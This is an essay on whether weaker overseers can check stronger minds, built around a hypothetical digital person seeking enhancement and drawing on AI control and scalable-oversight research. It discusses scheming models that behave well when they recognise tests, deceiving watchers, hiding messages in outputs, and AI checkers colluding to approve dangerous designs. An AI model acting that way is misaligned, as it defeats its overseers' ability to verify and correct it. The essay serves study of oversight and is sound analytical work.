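# Can weaker overseers govern stronger minds?

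## The question and the words it needs

A digital person is a person who runs as software on a computer. The usual example is an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and remember as the original did. Nobody has made one yet, but philosophers and forecasters have written a good deal about how a society of digital people might govern itself. One problem they discuss is who would be fit to oversee citizens who can raise their own intelligence.

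Suppose Ines, a digital person, has spent some years studying the structure of her own mind. She applies to a licensing office for permission to run an enhanced version of herself with a redesigned working memory, and attaches several hundred pages on the design and why it is safe. The official deciding her case is conscientious and well trained, but already less able than Ines. He could not have written the application, and he cannot follow the harder parts of it. If he grants it, the gap in ability between them will widen.

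He might refuse for that reason alone, or ask to be enhanced himself before he decides. He might also look for ways to test her claims without being her equal. The question here is whether such tests exist, and for which of her claims.

### Digital persons and enhancement

Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans do, and that a computer can also copy them and run them faster or slower. According to the EA Forum's *Digital person*, he uses the term for both emulations and digital "descendants" of humanity, which need not reproduce any human brain. In a companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, he calls the technology hypothetical but says he believes it is realistic. A digital person differs from other software in having moral and legal standing, so editing Ines or switching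 her off is something done to a person.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give one reason why someone might need permission to alter her own mind in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims. She may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing her motives, and the new motives may then make her unwilling to change back. They suggest restricting certain kinds of mental modification. They also think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house minds, because one mind could imprison or copy another inside a private computer without anybody outside knowing.

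Enhancement can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Faster thinking is the easiest to picture. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a speed advantage of only 10% gives a mind more than an extra month of thought every year. Karnofsky allows for speed-ups of a thousand times or more. If Ines thought a thousand times faster than the official, she would live through about eleven months during the official's eight-hour working day.

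More copies help less reliably, because some work can't be split up. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule about computer processors. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If nine tenths of the task can run in parallel, a hundred processors make it about nine times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to a hundred copies of Ines working on one design.

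Better thinking is the ability to do intellectual work that other minds cannot in practice do, however long they take. Enhancement in the strict sense raises a mind's cognitive ability in this way, whereas speed and copying supply more of the ability it already had. The distinction is not sharp, however. *Superintelligence 5* notes that each form of superiority could eventually lead to the others, and Sotala describes one route, in which a mind makes thousands of copies of itself, modifies each one differently, tests them at length and keeps the ones that improve. He supposes that the experimenter deletes the rest, which raises a moral question if each copy counts as a person.

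### Capping everyone, or enhancing the overseers too

A society could avoid the official's difficulty by forbidding anyone to exceed a certain level of mental ability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a similar cap for artificial intelligence, with hard limits on the computation used to train a system and on the speed at which it runs. A cap on people would deprive everyone of whatever the better minds would have discovered, and it would restrict people who had no intention of harming anyone.

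The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in a post that *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, quotes at length. He asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, stupid ones that would stay lower in status. Hanson compares this to preferring dull and sickly immigrants in order to feel superior to them. He would rather have capable newcomers and work on a law that both sides accept. Cortese (2014) raises the problem of enforcement in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, doubting that an international ban on self-improving AI would hold, because whoever broke it would gain the means to escape punishment.

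Cortese's alternative is to raise everyone together. His self-improving AI would advance in increments. At each one, it would devise a test to compare its intelligence with humans', find a way to bring humans up to its level, and only then move on, so that nobody would ever be superintelligent relative to anybody else. His motive is partly moral, since he objects to any single mind, even a benevolent one, deciding humanity's fate. He concedes that keeping the two level is hard because software is far easier to modify than a brain. In a society where citizens and officials all run as software, much of that obstacle disappears, and enhancing the official alongside Ines looks more practical. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) raises a similar concern about existing institutions: a US government that falls further behind the private sector in using AI would be unable to respond effectively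 to the gravest dangers AI creates.

Such proposals rest on the assumption that nobody can oversee a mind smarter than their own. If that is true, a state must either enhance its officials whenever it lets citizens advance or hold citizens back until the officials catch up. If it is false, or true only for some kinds of oversight, the state has more options.

An overseer is anyone with the task and the power to check what another mind does and to stop it. Leading overseers are more able than those they oversee, in-step overseers are as able, and trailing overseers are less able. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseen and the overseer. These terms are relative, so the same official may lead most of the citizens on his list and trail Ines. Giving him the same enhancement as Ines would not by itself make him her in-step overseer, because he started behind her.

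People who want leading overseers distrust any judge who can be outthought by the person under review. Others have designed institutions around trailing overseers. Bostrom sketches a hierarchy of emulations in which weaker supervisors watch over stronger subordinates. Bostrom and Shulman mention a smaller arrangement, in which an earlier saved state of a person observes the effects of a later modification and then approves or vetoes it. If the modification was an enhancement that worked, the earlier Ines would be a trailing overseer of the later one. Even a policy of keeping everyone level needs some trailing oversight, because someone has to reach each new level first, and at that moment every possible overseer is less able than she is.

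### What overseers do

"Oversight" runs together at least three jobs, and the official may need to do all of them.

He has to check a piece of work. Ines claims that her redesigned memory will not corrupt old memories, and whether that is true doesn't depend on who claims it or why.

He also has to predict the enhanced Ines's conduct, meaning what she will do once she is running. Cortese thinks this is hopeless. On this view, unpredictability is part of superior intelligence, because a mind whose thoughts we could foresee would have nothing new to offer us. That seems right about details but too strong as a general rule. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's next move, but can foresee that it will be legal and that the grandmaster will probably win. How much the official needs to foresee depends on which outcomes he fears.

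He also has to detect any concealed aim. Ines may want the enhancement for a purpose she left out of her application. In that case she is working against him, and she chose most of the evidence he has. Bostrom and Shulman remark that even if an AI is trustworthy, humans would find it hard to verify this, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), therefore wants researchers to evaluate oversight methods separately under the assumption that the strongest AI models are not scheming against their overseers and under the assumption that they are. A scheming model could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

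Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at another. An overseer can confirm that a proof is correct without noticing that the person who supplied it is a liar, or recognize that a designer is honest but miss a fatal mistake in the design. Experiments on oversight usually test one job at a time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes games between AI models in which the overseer judges a debate, searches code for a planted flaw, or tries to identify the player with a hidden role. These games correspond roughly to judging a claim, checking work and detecting concealment, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

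Engels and colleagues also separate general ability from ability at overseeing. They rate each model on general ability, and separately on how well it oversees and how well it evades oversight in a particular game. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a player is intelligent enough to play at all, then rises with intelligence until there is nothing left to learn. Their example is a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" can always win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. Working backwards, the same is true of 11, 6 and 1. Anyone who knows this can play perfectly, and more intelligence doesn't help. In the same way, an official could in principle be less able than Ines in general but match her at the one thing he has to do. The example doesn't show how often real oversight is like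 this game.

Several other advantages, such as speed and number, can be mistaken for ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that acts faster than a person can review its work from an agent that operates outside the reviewer's expertise. If the licensing office may pause Ines or run her slowly, the official can take as long as he wants to review her work, but he may still not understand it. If a hundred copies of Ines file a hundred applications, the office may need more officials, but not cleverer ones.

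How much access overseers have to the stronger mind may matter most. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that overseers could test an AI in many simulated situations, including some designed to bring out bad behaviour, and might even be able to read its thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether any crime is taking place there and then discards its memories of the visit. With that access, an inspector could learn things that a much smarter one would miss from outside, though the people inspected would lose much of their privacy.

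### Provers and verifiers

Computer scientists use the terms "prover" and "verifier" for the stronger and weaker parties in an exchange. The prover makes a claim but is not trusted, and the verifier decides whether to accept the claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies these terms to a person who questions a language model, using a conference timetable as its example.

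Suppose the timetable has to meet 100 requirements, such as that a particular speaker is never in two rooms at once or that a particular room never holds two talks at the same hour. A program produces a timetable and reports that it has no conflicts. The organiser, who could not have drawn it up herself, picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If there are any conflicts, she has at least a one in 100 chance of finding one, however clever the program is, and she can repeat the check as often as she likes. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency" because she never has to look inside the program.

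Such a procedure should have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover with a true claim can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an organiser could get perfect soundness by rejecting every timetable or perfect completeness by accepting every one.

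Random checks save labour when a falsehood is bound to show up in many places. If ten of the 100 requirements fail, 29 random checks will miss all ten less than 5% of the time. If only one fails, the organiser needs about 300 random checks for the same assurance, and would do better to go through the whole list once. Zhang and colleagues note that every additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. People make mistakes, and if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of 100, a flawless timetable has only about a 75% chance of passing all 29 checks.

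A failure of soundness means the licensing office approves a dangerous enhancement, while a failure of completeness means it refuses a harmless one and denies Ines a freedom she should have had. The office has nothing like the organiser's list. Zhang and colleagues confine their analysis to statements with a definite truth value, and they require each application to show how likely a check is to expose a false claim. "The redesigned memory preserves old memories" might be put in that form with some work, but "The new Ines will be a good neighbour" is much harder to break into items that anyone could look up.

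### Scalable oversight

AI researchers already face a version of the official's problem, which they call scalable oversight, though they do not all mean the same thing by the term. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight in training AI, so their concern was a shortage of overseers' time. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills, which is a problem of capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is closer to Bowman's sense, since it describes techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones.

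Much of this research tries to close the gap. Ansh describes scalable oversight as strengthening the overseer, often with help from the system being supervised, until the overseer and helpers together are more capable than that system. He contrasts it with weak-to-strong generalization, which leaves the overseer weak and tries to make the stronger system learn the right lesson from imperfect instruction. The official has a similar choice between becoming more capable and finding a method that works for a less capable overseer.

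Practice is at an early stage. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, nobody has verified that the AI systems that would do the overseeing are aligned, meaning that they have the aims their makers intended.

Much of the evidence about capability gaps comes from this field, and applying it to Ines takes some care. AI developers routinely copy a model, put it through thousands of staged temptations and retrain it if it fails. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. An official who wanted to copy and test Ines in the same way would have to ask her first, and presumably each copy too.

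## The argument that overseers must lead

The case for leading or in-step overseers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer can stop only what it can recognise as harmful.
2. Recognising that an act is harmful takes at least as much ability as producing it.
3. Citizens' ability keeps rising.
4. Overseers must therefore rise with the citizens, or ahead of them.

The argument depends most on the second premise. Without it, a trailing overseer might recognise harm perfectly well, however far the citizens advanced.

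### Stopping what one cannot recognise

The first premise looks almost like a truism. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each step relies on the one before. A thermostat that cannot read the temperature will heat the room at the wrong times, however powerful the boiler. An official who can switch off any program but cannot tell a dangerous one from a safe one has much the same problem. European law relies on a similar idea. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents inside companies, notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to interpret them as well as override them.

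Yet people often stop harms they can't recognise. A customs officer who can't identify a powder can still keep it out of the country. Likewise, the official can refuse every application he doesn't understand, blocking the harmful ones without knowing which they are. Incentives can also influence acts that no overseer sees. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company promises its drivers a bonus for reaching a target, and the bonus affects decisions on the road that no manager reviews.

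Refusing everything has drawbacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that a sponge would do if all we wanted was an object that does nothing dangerous, but a sponge doesn't prevent somebody else from building the dangerous thing. A licensing office that refused everyone would have the same problem, since citizens might enhance themselves on private hardware. It would also wrong every applicant whose plans were harmless.

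The first premise therefore needs a qualification. An overseer who wants to let harmless acts through must have some way to tell them from harmful ones. The second premise concerns how much ability that takes.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best-known support for the second premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct states or moves available.

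Suppose any of eight disturbances may strike a system, and its regulator can make four responses. The table gives the outcome of each combination. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always made the same response would get a different outcome for each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Response W | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | c | d | e |
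| 2 | c | **a** | e | d |
| 3 | d | e | **a** | c |
| 4 | e | d | c | **a** |
| 5 | **b** | f | g | h |
| 6 | f | **b** | h | g |
| 7 | g | h | **b** | f |
| 8 | h | g | f | **b** |

The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and then picks a column. The bold cells show its best play, which leaves two outcomes, a and b. It cannot reduce them to one, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the four columns and so can cover at most four of the eight rows. If only outcome a is acceptable, the regulator fails against half the disturbances.

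In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, and only more responses can lower that minimum. If we measure each variety by its logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). With logarithms to base 2, eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and four responses have 2, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two outcomes.

This leads to the second premise if the disturbances are things a stronger mind might do and the responses are things its overseer can do about them. As the mind becomes more able, it has more options, so an overseer with a fixed set of responses will let through a wider range of results. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a stronger version, the "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. If complexity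 increases with ability, this law is very nearly the second premise.

But variety counts responses, and a mind can have many responses without being intelligent. A clerk with eight responses and a list that matches them to disturbances has more variety than a genius with only four. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's statement of the law in terms of communication: a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". An office can widen that channel by hiring more staff or checking more often. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system that measures the temperature once a year, which will fail however strong its boiler is. They also hold that the law concerns what a system will do, not what it can do. If an official has the power to suspend Ines's licence but would never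 use it, that power does not count as a response.

The arithmetic also depends on the rule that no outcome repeats within a column. Add a fifth response, "refuse", which leaves Ines as she is whatever she has applied for. Every cell in that column holds the same outcome, so one response now deals with all eight disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such cases by subtracting a further term K, for variety that the system absorbs without any matching response:

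V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

In the "refuse" column, K is 3 bits and the minimum number of outcomes falls to one. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison can only increase or decrease its random movement, but those two actions are normally enough for it to cope with a complicated environment.

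A useful office would grant the safe applications and refuse the dangerous ones. The official needs only two responses to do this, provided he matches them to the right applications. His difficulty is finding out which row of the table an application belongs to, and Ashby's calculation assumes that the regulator already knows this.

### The good-regulator theorem

A second result from cybernetics seems to address what the regulator has to know. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that modelling is a necessary part of control. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, so the hunter has to vary his aim to keep the result, a hit, the same.

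In their mathematics, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator succeeds to the extent that outcomes are predictable, meaning that their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is low. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

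The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the response whose outcome was already more common, outcomes would become more predictable and their entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not among the most successful. A best regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and its designer can remove that randomness without changing the outcomes.

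*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites both this theorem and Ashby's law in discussing whether anyone can control advanced AI. The argument that overseers must lead would be roughly that the official must contain a model of Ines to oversee her, and that a model good enough to predict her would have to think as well as she does.

The theorem doesn't support this, because it counts any fixed rule that assigns a response to each state as a "model". An official who refuses everybody is following such a rule, with *h*(*s*) = "refuse" for every *s*, and so counts as a model of every applicant. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a regulator could copy its input to its output and still qualify, and that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. Conant and Ashby conceded that equally successful regulators need not be models, though they called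 such regulators unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the theorem's definitions are loose.

Later versions are sounder, but they don't help the second premise much. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret anything that keeps a system within acceptable bounds as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information from its senses. But those beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain why some simple robots do well with no apparent model.

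*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* identifies conditions under which a regulator does need a model. Information arrives in two batches, and the second determines which of many possible decisions the regulator will face. If those decisions are varied enough, a regulator that decides as well as possible and stores as little as possible must keep everything the first batch revealed about the system, as a probability for each state the system might be in. An official who has to settle one question about Ines can throw away whatever is irrelevant to it. A guardian who had to be ready for any question about her would need a much fuller model, but it would still be a record of what he had learned about her and would not have to reproduce her thinking.

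Conant and Ashby also draw a distinction that matters more for licensing, between control by cause and control by error. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain produces heat, which is control by error. Normally, nerves in its skin detect cold air and prompt the response before the blood cools, which is control by cause. An office that rules on enhancements in advance is trying to control by cause, so it has to know what sort of design leads to harm. An office that waits for complaints controls by error and only has to recognise harm once it has happened, which a weaker overseer may find much easier. But some harm always comes first, so no overseer can rely on this method if the first mistake could be fatal, as Yudkowsky expects with AI.

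### Plans that nobody could check

Yudkowsky gives the second premise its most forceful defence. He argues that a mind smarter than ours in some domain will consider options we don't think of, and that its plans will take effect through a world we only partly understand. He concludes that if an output of such a mind is "pivotal", meaning powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI, humans can't make it safe to use by checking it first. He says that if we could follow all the effects of the plan in advance, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. He compares us to people in the thirteenth century who see a correct design for an air conditioner but don't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

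The claim is narrower than the second premise. It concerns plans that would change the course of history, while Ines wants a new working memory. Yudkowsky also allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. But he is pessimistic about complicated domains that we understand poorly, such as the human mind. A redesigned mind is at least as hard to understand, so his pessimism applies to the official's situation too.

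Yudkowsky's argument is also a problem for overseers who only keep pace with those they oversee. He points out that you couldn't be sure of foreseeing everything in the plans of a hostile human as clever as you. If so, equal ability is not enough for that kind of checking, and keeping officials level with citizens would not make it possible.

Yudkowsky, too, has used the example of the stronger chess player in other writings. We can predict that the stronger player will win, though not which moves they will make, because we know what chess players are trying to do. If the official knew what Ines wanted, he could predict a good deal about where her enhancement would lead without following her reasoning. But if he were wrong about her aims, her extra ability would only make her better at achieving the ones he had missed. Watching her might not reveal his mistake, since *AGI Ruin* warns that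 an intelligence aware of its strategic position can choose its visible behaviour to deceive whoever is watching.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raises a different objection. It argues that overseers will more often face acts they could understand if they had the time than acts they could never understand. A programmer reviewing an AI's change to a large piece of software might find a hidden flaw in a month but have only an hour. Suppose the licensing office has 5,000 working days a year for 1,000 applications. It can spend five days on each, so an application that needs twenty will go through only partly read, even if the official could understand all of it. The essay grants that the distinction between lacking time and lacking ability disappears for acts so subtle that checking one would use up all the available time. For less subtle acts, the office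 can make up for some of the official's lack of ability by giving him more time. Many computer scientists would also dispute the assumption that checking a piece of work is as hard as doing it.

### Whether ability keeps rising

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from machines. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. He sees no reason for progress to stop near the human level. He also warns that some problems appear only at high levels of ability, so lessons from weaker minds may mislead overseers about stronger ones. Ansh likewise considers it crucial that any method for strengthening overseers keeps working as the system they oversee grows stronger.

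In a society that licenses enhancement, though, how fast ability rises is partly a political decision, and the office can slow it. A rise in general ability also doesn't have to widen the gap at every task. Once a player has mastered the counting game that Engels and colleagues describe, a more intelligent opponent has no advantage. The third premise therefore leads to the conclusion only for tasks where more ability keeps giving the citizen an advantage over the person checking her.

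### Overseers who lead and still miss things

Suppose the state accepts the argument anyway and gives the official a larger enhancement than the one Ines has asked for, so that he is now cleverer than she is. A cleverer overseer may still not know what the agent knows, a problem that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked on safety at OpenAI, called informed oversight.

*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a problem in which a stronger overseer, B, rewards the work of a weaker agent, A. B wants the reward to reflect the work's quality. But A may have had thoughts while producing the work that never occurred to B, and B can't know what they were just by being more intelligent.

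One of the entry's examples is a sudoku with many possible solutions. A finds a complete solution and hands in part of it. B has to decide whether that part belongs to any complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions won't match what A handed in.

Another example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. A takes a string of digits beginning with 111, runs it through the function and gives B the result. B cannot tell whether the original string began with 111, even though B is more intelligent than A. Similarly, if A submits a picture of a cat, B may be unable to tell whether A has hidden a message in it.

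A reader's comment on the entry points out that only some of these claims have short proofs. A can prove having a full sudoku solution, or a string beginning with 111, by showing B the rest. But A has no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. Finding a message would disprove the claim, but failing to find one proves little. Similarly, Ines can show the official how her new memory stores a childhood summer, but she would have much more trouble showing that nothing in several hundred pages of design gives her a way around the office's controls.

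Arbital considers letting B watch A's thoughts as well as A's output. B would then have all the information A had, but would need to understand how A's mind works to use it. Two emulated humans presumably think more alike than two arbitrary AI systems do. But Ines is applying to change the part of her mind that the official would have to read.

Christiano later tried to describe an overseer without this weakness. In *Towards formalizing universality* he looks for a system that answers questions and is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Such an overseer would know everything the agent knows, including whatever a plan to trick it relied on, so the plan should fail. This requires less than understanding everything about how the agent works. A program that fits a straight line to a table of figures probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though the user would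 find the fit tedious to do by hand.

Nobody has shown that such overseers are possible. Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans could do arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. If they could, a group might be well enough informed to oversee a mind more able than any of its members. Otherwise, a leading overseer would still need a way to learn what the agent knows. Either way, the second premise is wrong about the overseer's main qualification. Someone judging Ines's design needs to know what she knows about its safety, and superior intelligence is only one way to learn that.

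### Who oversees the enhanced overseers?

If the second premise is true of citizens, it is also true of overseers. Once the official is more able than every citizen, no citizen can recognise the harm he might do, so somebody more able must watch him, and somebody more able still must watch that person. Because the number of minds is finite, the chain must end, either in one person whom nobody can oversee or in a group of equals who oversee one another. *The CASE Framework* associates the question of who governs the governor with second-order cybernetics, which extends the study of control to the observers themselves.

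Yudkowsky doubts that such a group would keep its members honest. He imagines one superintelligence designing a machine and another, with different aims, checking the design. The designer could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approved. If the checker could verify that commitment, both would benefit from letting a dangerous design through. Yudkowsky thinks human-level minds cannot verify each other's commitments this way, so enhancing the overseers could give them a new way to collude. Digital officials might acquire this ability sooner than most, because they run as software that other officials can inspect.

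A single overseer at the top raises an older political problem. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable cognitive abilities. The paper draws on Robert Dahl's critique of guardianship, the idea that those who know best should rule, and on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. By Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent overseer dominates citizens who cannot effectively contest its actions. Joseph Raz's test is more permissive. People can accept an authority because of its track record without following its reasoning, but they must still be able to judge that record. Rost also finds that safeguards which work independently when the difference in ability is modest tend to fail together when it is extreme.

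Defenders of leading overseers could reply that citizens have simpler ways to restrain them. The state could publish their decisions and limit their terms, or allow them only to pause and refuse, which would leave less to watch. Any of these might work, but only if less able people can keep a more able mind in check, which the second premise denies. Defenders who rely on these measures need a reason to think the premise holds for Ines but not for the official. They might say that he can take only a few actions and she can take many. But the state could also narrow that difference by restricting what her licence allows her to do.

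## When checking is easier than doing

The argument for leading overseers depends on its second premise, that recognising harm takes at least as much ability as producing it. Everyday life seems full of exceptions. Someone who gave up on a crossword can usually see that the published solution is right, and a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea that checking can be easier than doing, which applies to some problems but not others.

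### Answers that come with proofs

Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 takes a minute with pencil and paper and gives 2,021,027. Finding the two primes from their product takes longer. Someone who tried dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn would fail 168 times before reaching 1,009. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a human lifetime. Once somebody names the two primes, anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

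Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that for a question *n* digits long, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, the number 1,009 is a proof that the answer to "Does 2,021,027 have a factor between 2 and 1,500?" is yes.

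P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer doesn't need a proof. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P differs from NP, which means that some questions in NP cannot be answered quickly without help. Factoring might turn out to be easy even if the conjecture is true.

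A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is "yes". A conference organiser can show that a timetable without conflicts exists by producing one. If none exists, she may have no short way to prove it, just as Ines may have no short way to prove that nothing is hidden in her design.

### Freivalds' check

A checker can also save work on problems that are already fairly easy. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns each, the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, which is a billion if *n* is 1,000.

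In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, without computing it. A prover supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C. The verifier tosses a coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *r*, then A by the result, and compares that with C times *r*. If the claim is true, the two columns always match. Each of the three multiplications takes about *n*² steps, so for *n* = 1,000 the check takes about three million steps.

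Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier's two coin tosses can come out in four ways:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
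| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

She catches an error at least half the time. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries differs from the true one by some amount *d*. Suppose the verifier has tossed every coin except the one for that entry's column. Changing the last coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between her two results, in that entry's row, by *d*. The gap cannot be zero both before and after the change, so at least one of the coin's two outcomes exposes the error. If she repeats the check 20 times with fresh coins, she will miss a false claim less than once in a million. That takes about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

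The prover's intelligence doesn't affect these odds, provided the verifier tosses her coins after the prover has committed to C. A prover who knew the results of the tosses in advance could easily construct a false C that passed.

Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, and a long-standing conjecture held that the best possible method would take little more than *n*² steps, which would leave Freivalds' check with almost no advantage on very large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026, with a partly machine-checked proof that the best method takes about *n*^2.25 steps. If the proof is correct, the advantage of checking grows in proportion to the fourth root of *n* and, unlike the advantage for NP in general, doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

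### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people read too much into examples like these. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The conjecture therefore applies only to problems that are easy to check.

His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Writing one that halts is trivial, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could search every possible proof in arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. To know whether it halts, you would have to know whether arithmetic is consistent.

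A commenter on the post gives a simpler example. Anyone can multiply two primes together. But someone who is given only 2,021,027, and has to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, has no known shortcut and must in effect factor it.

In Wentworth's view, checking becomes hard when the checker must judge whatever they receive, including work an adversary has designed to fool them. People producing their own work can stick to what they understand. The official might write a modest improvement to somebody's memory and be sure it was safe, but still be unable to judge the design Ines sent him.

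In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues from household goods such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them at length, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he would have paid to avoid. Buyers miss these flaws mainly because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, the official might test Ines's design for lost memories and hidden functions, but never think to ask whether it would gradually make her indifferent to her friends.

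Waiting to see what goes wrong may not help either. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails after launch, a worker still can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. If the enhanced Ines became unhappy after a year, the office might find it just as hard to tell whether the design was to blame.

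### What the verifier may refuse

Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful about delegating work to AI, replied to the post on the halting problem with the example of asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely taller than that, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you could also just ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one they can't understand.

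Other commenters make the point in terms of proofs. Whoever supplied the puzzling program gave no reason to believe it halts. The verifier can demand a reason along with the program and reject any that is too hard to follow. Similarly, someone who claims that 2,021,027 is the product of two primes can provide the primes.

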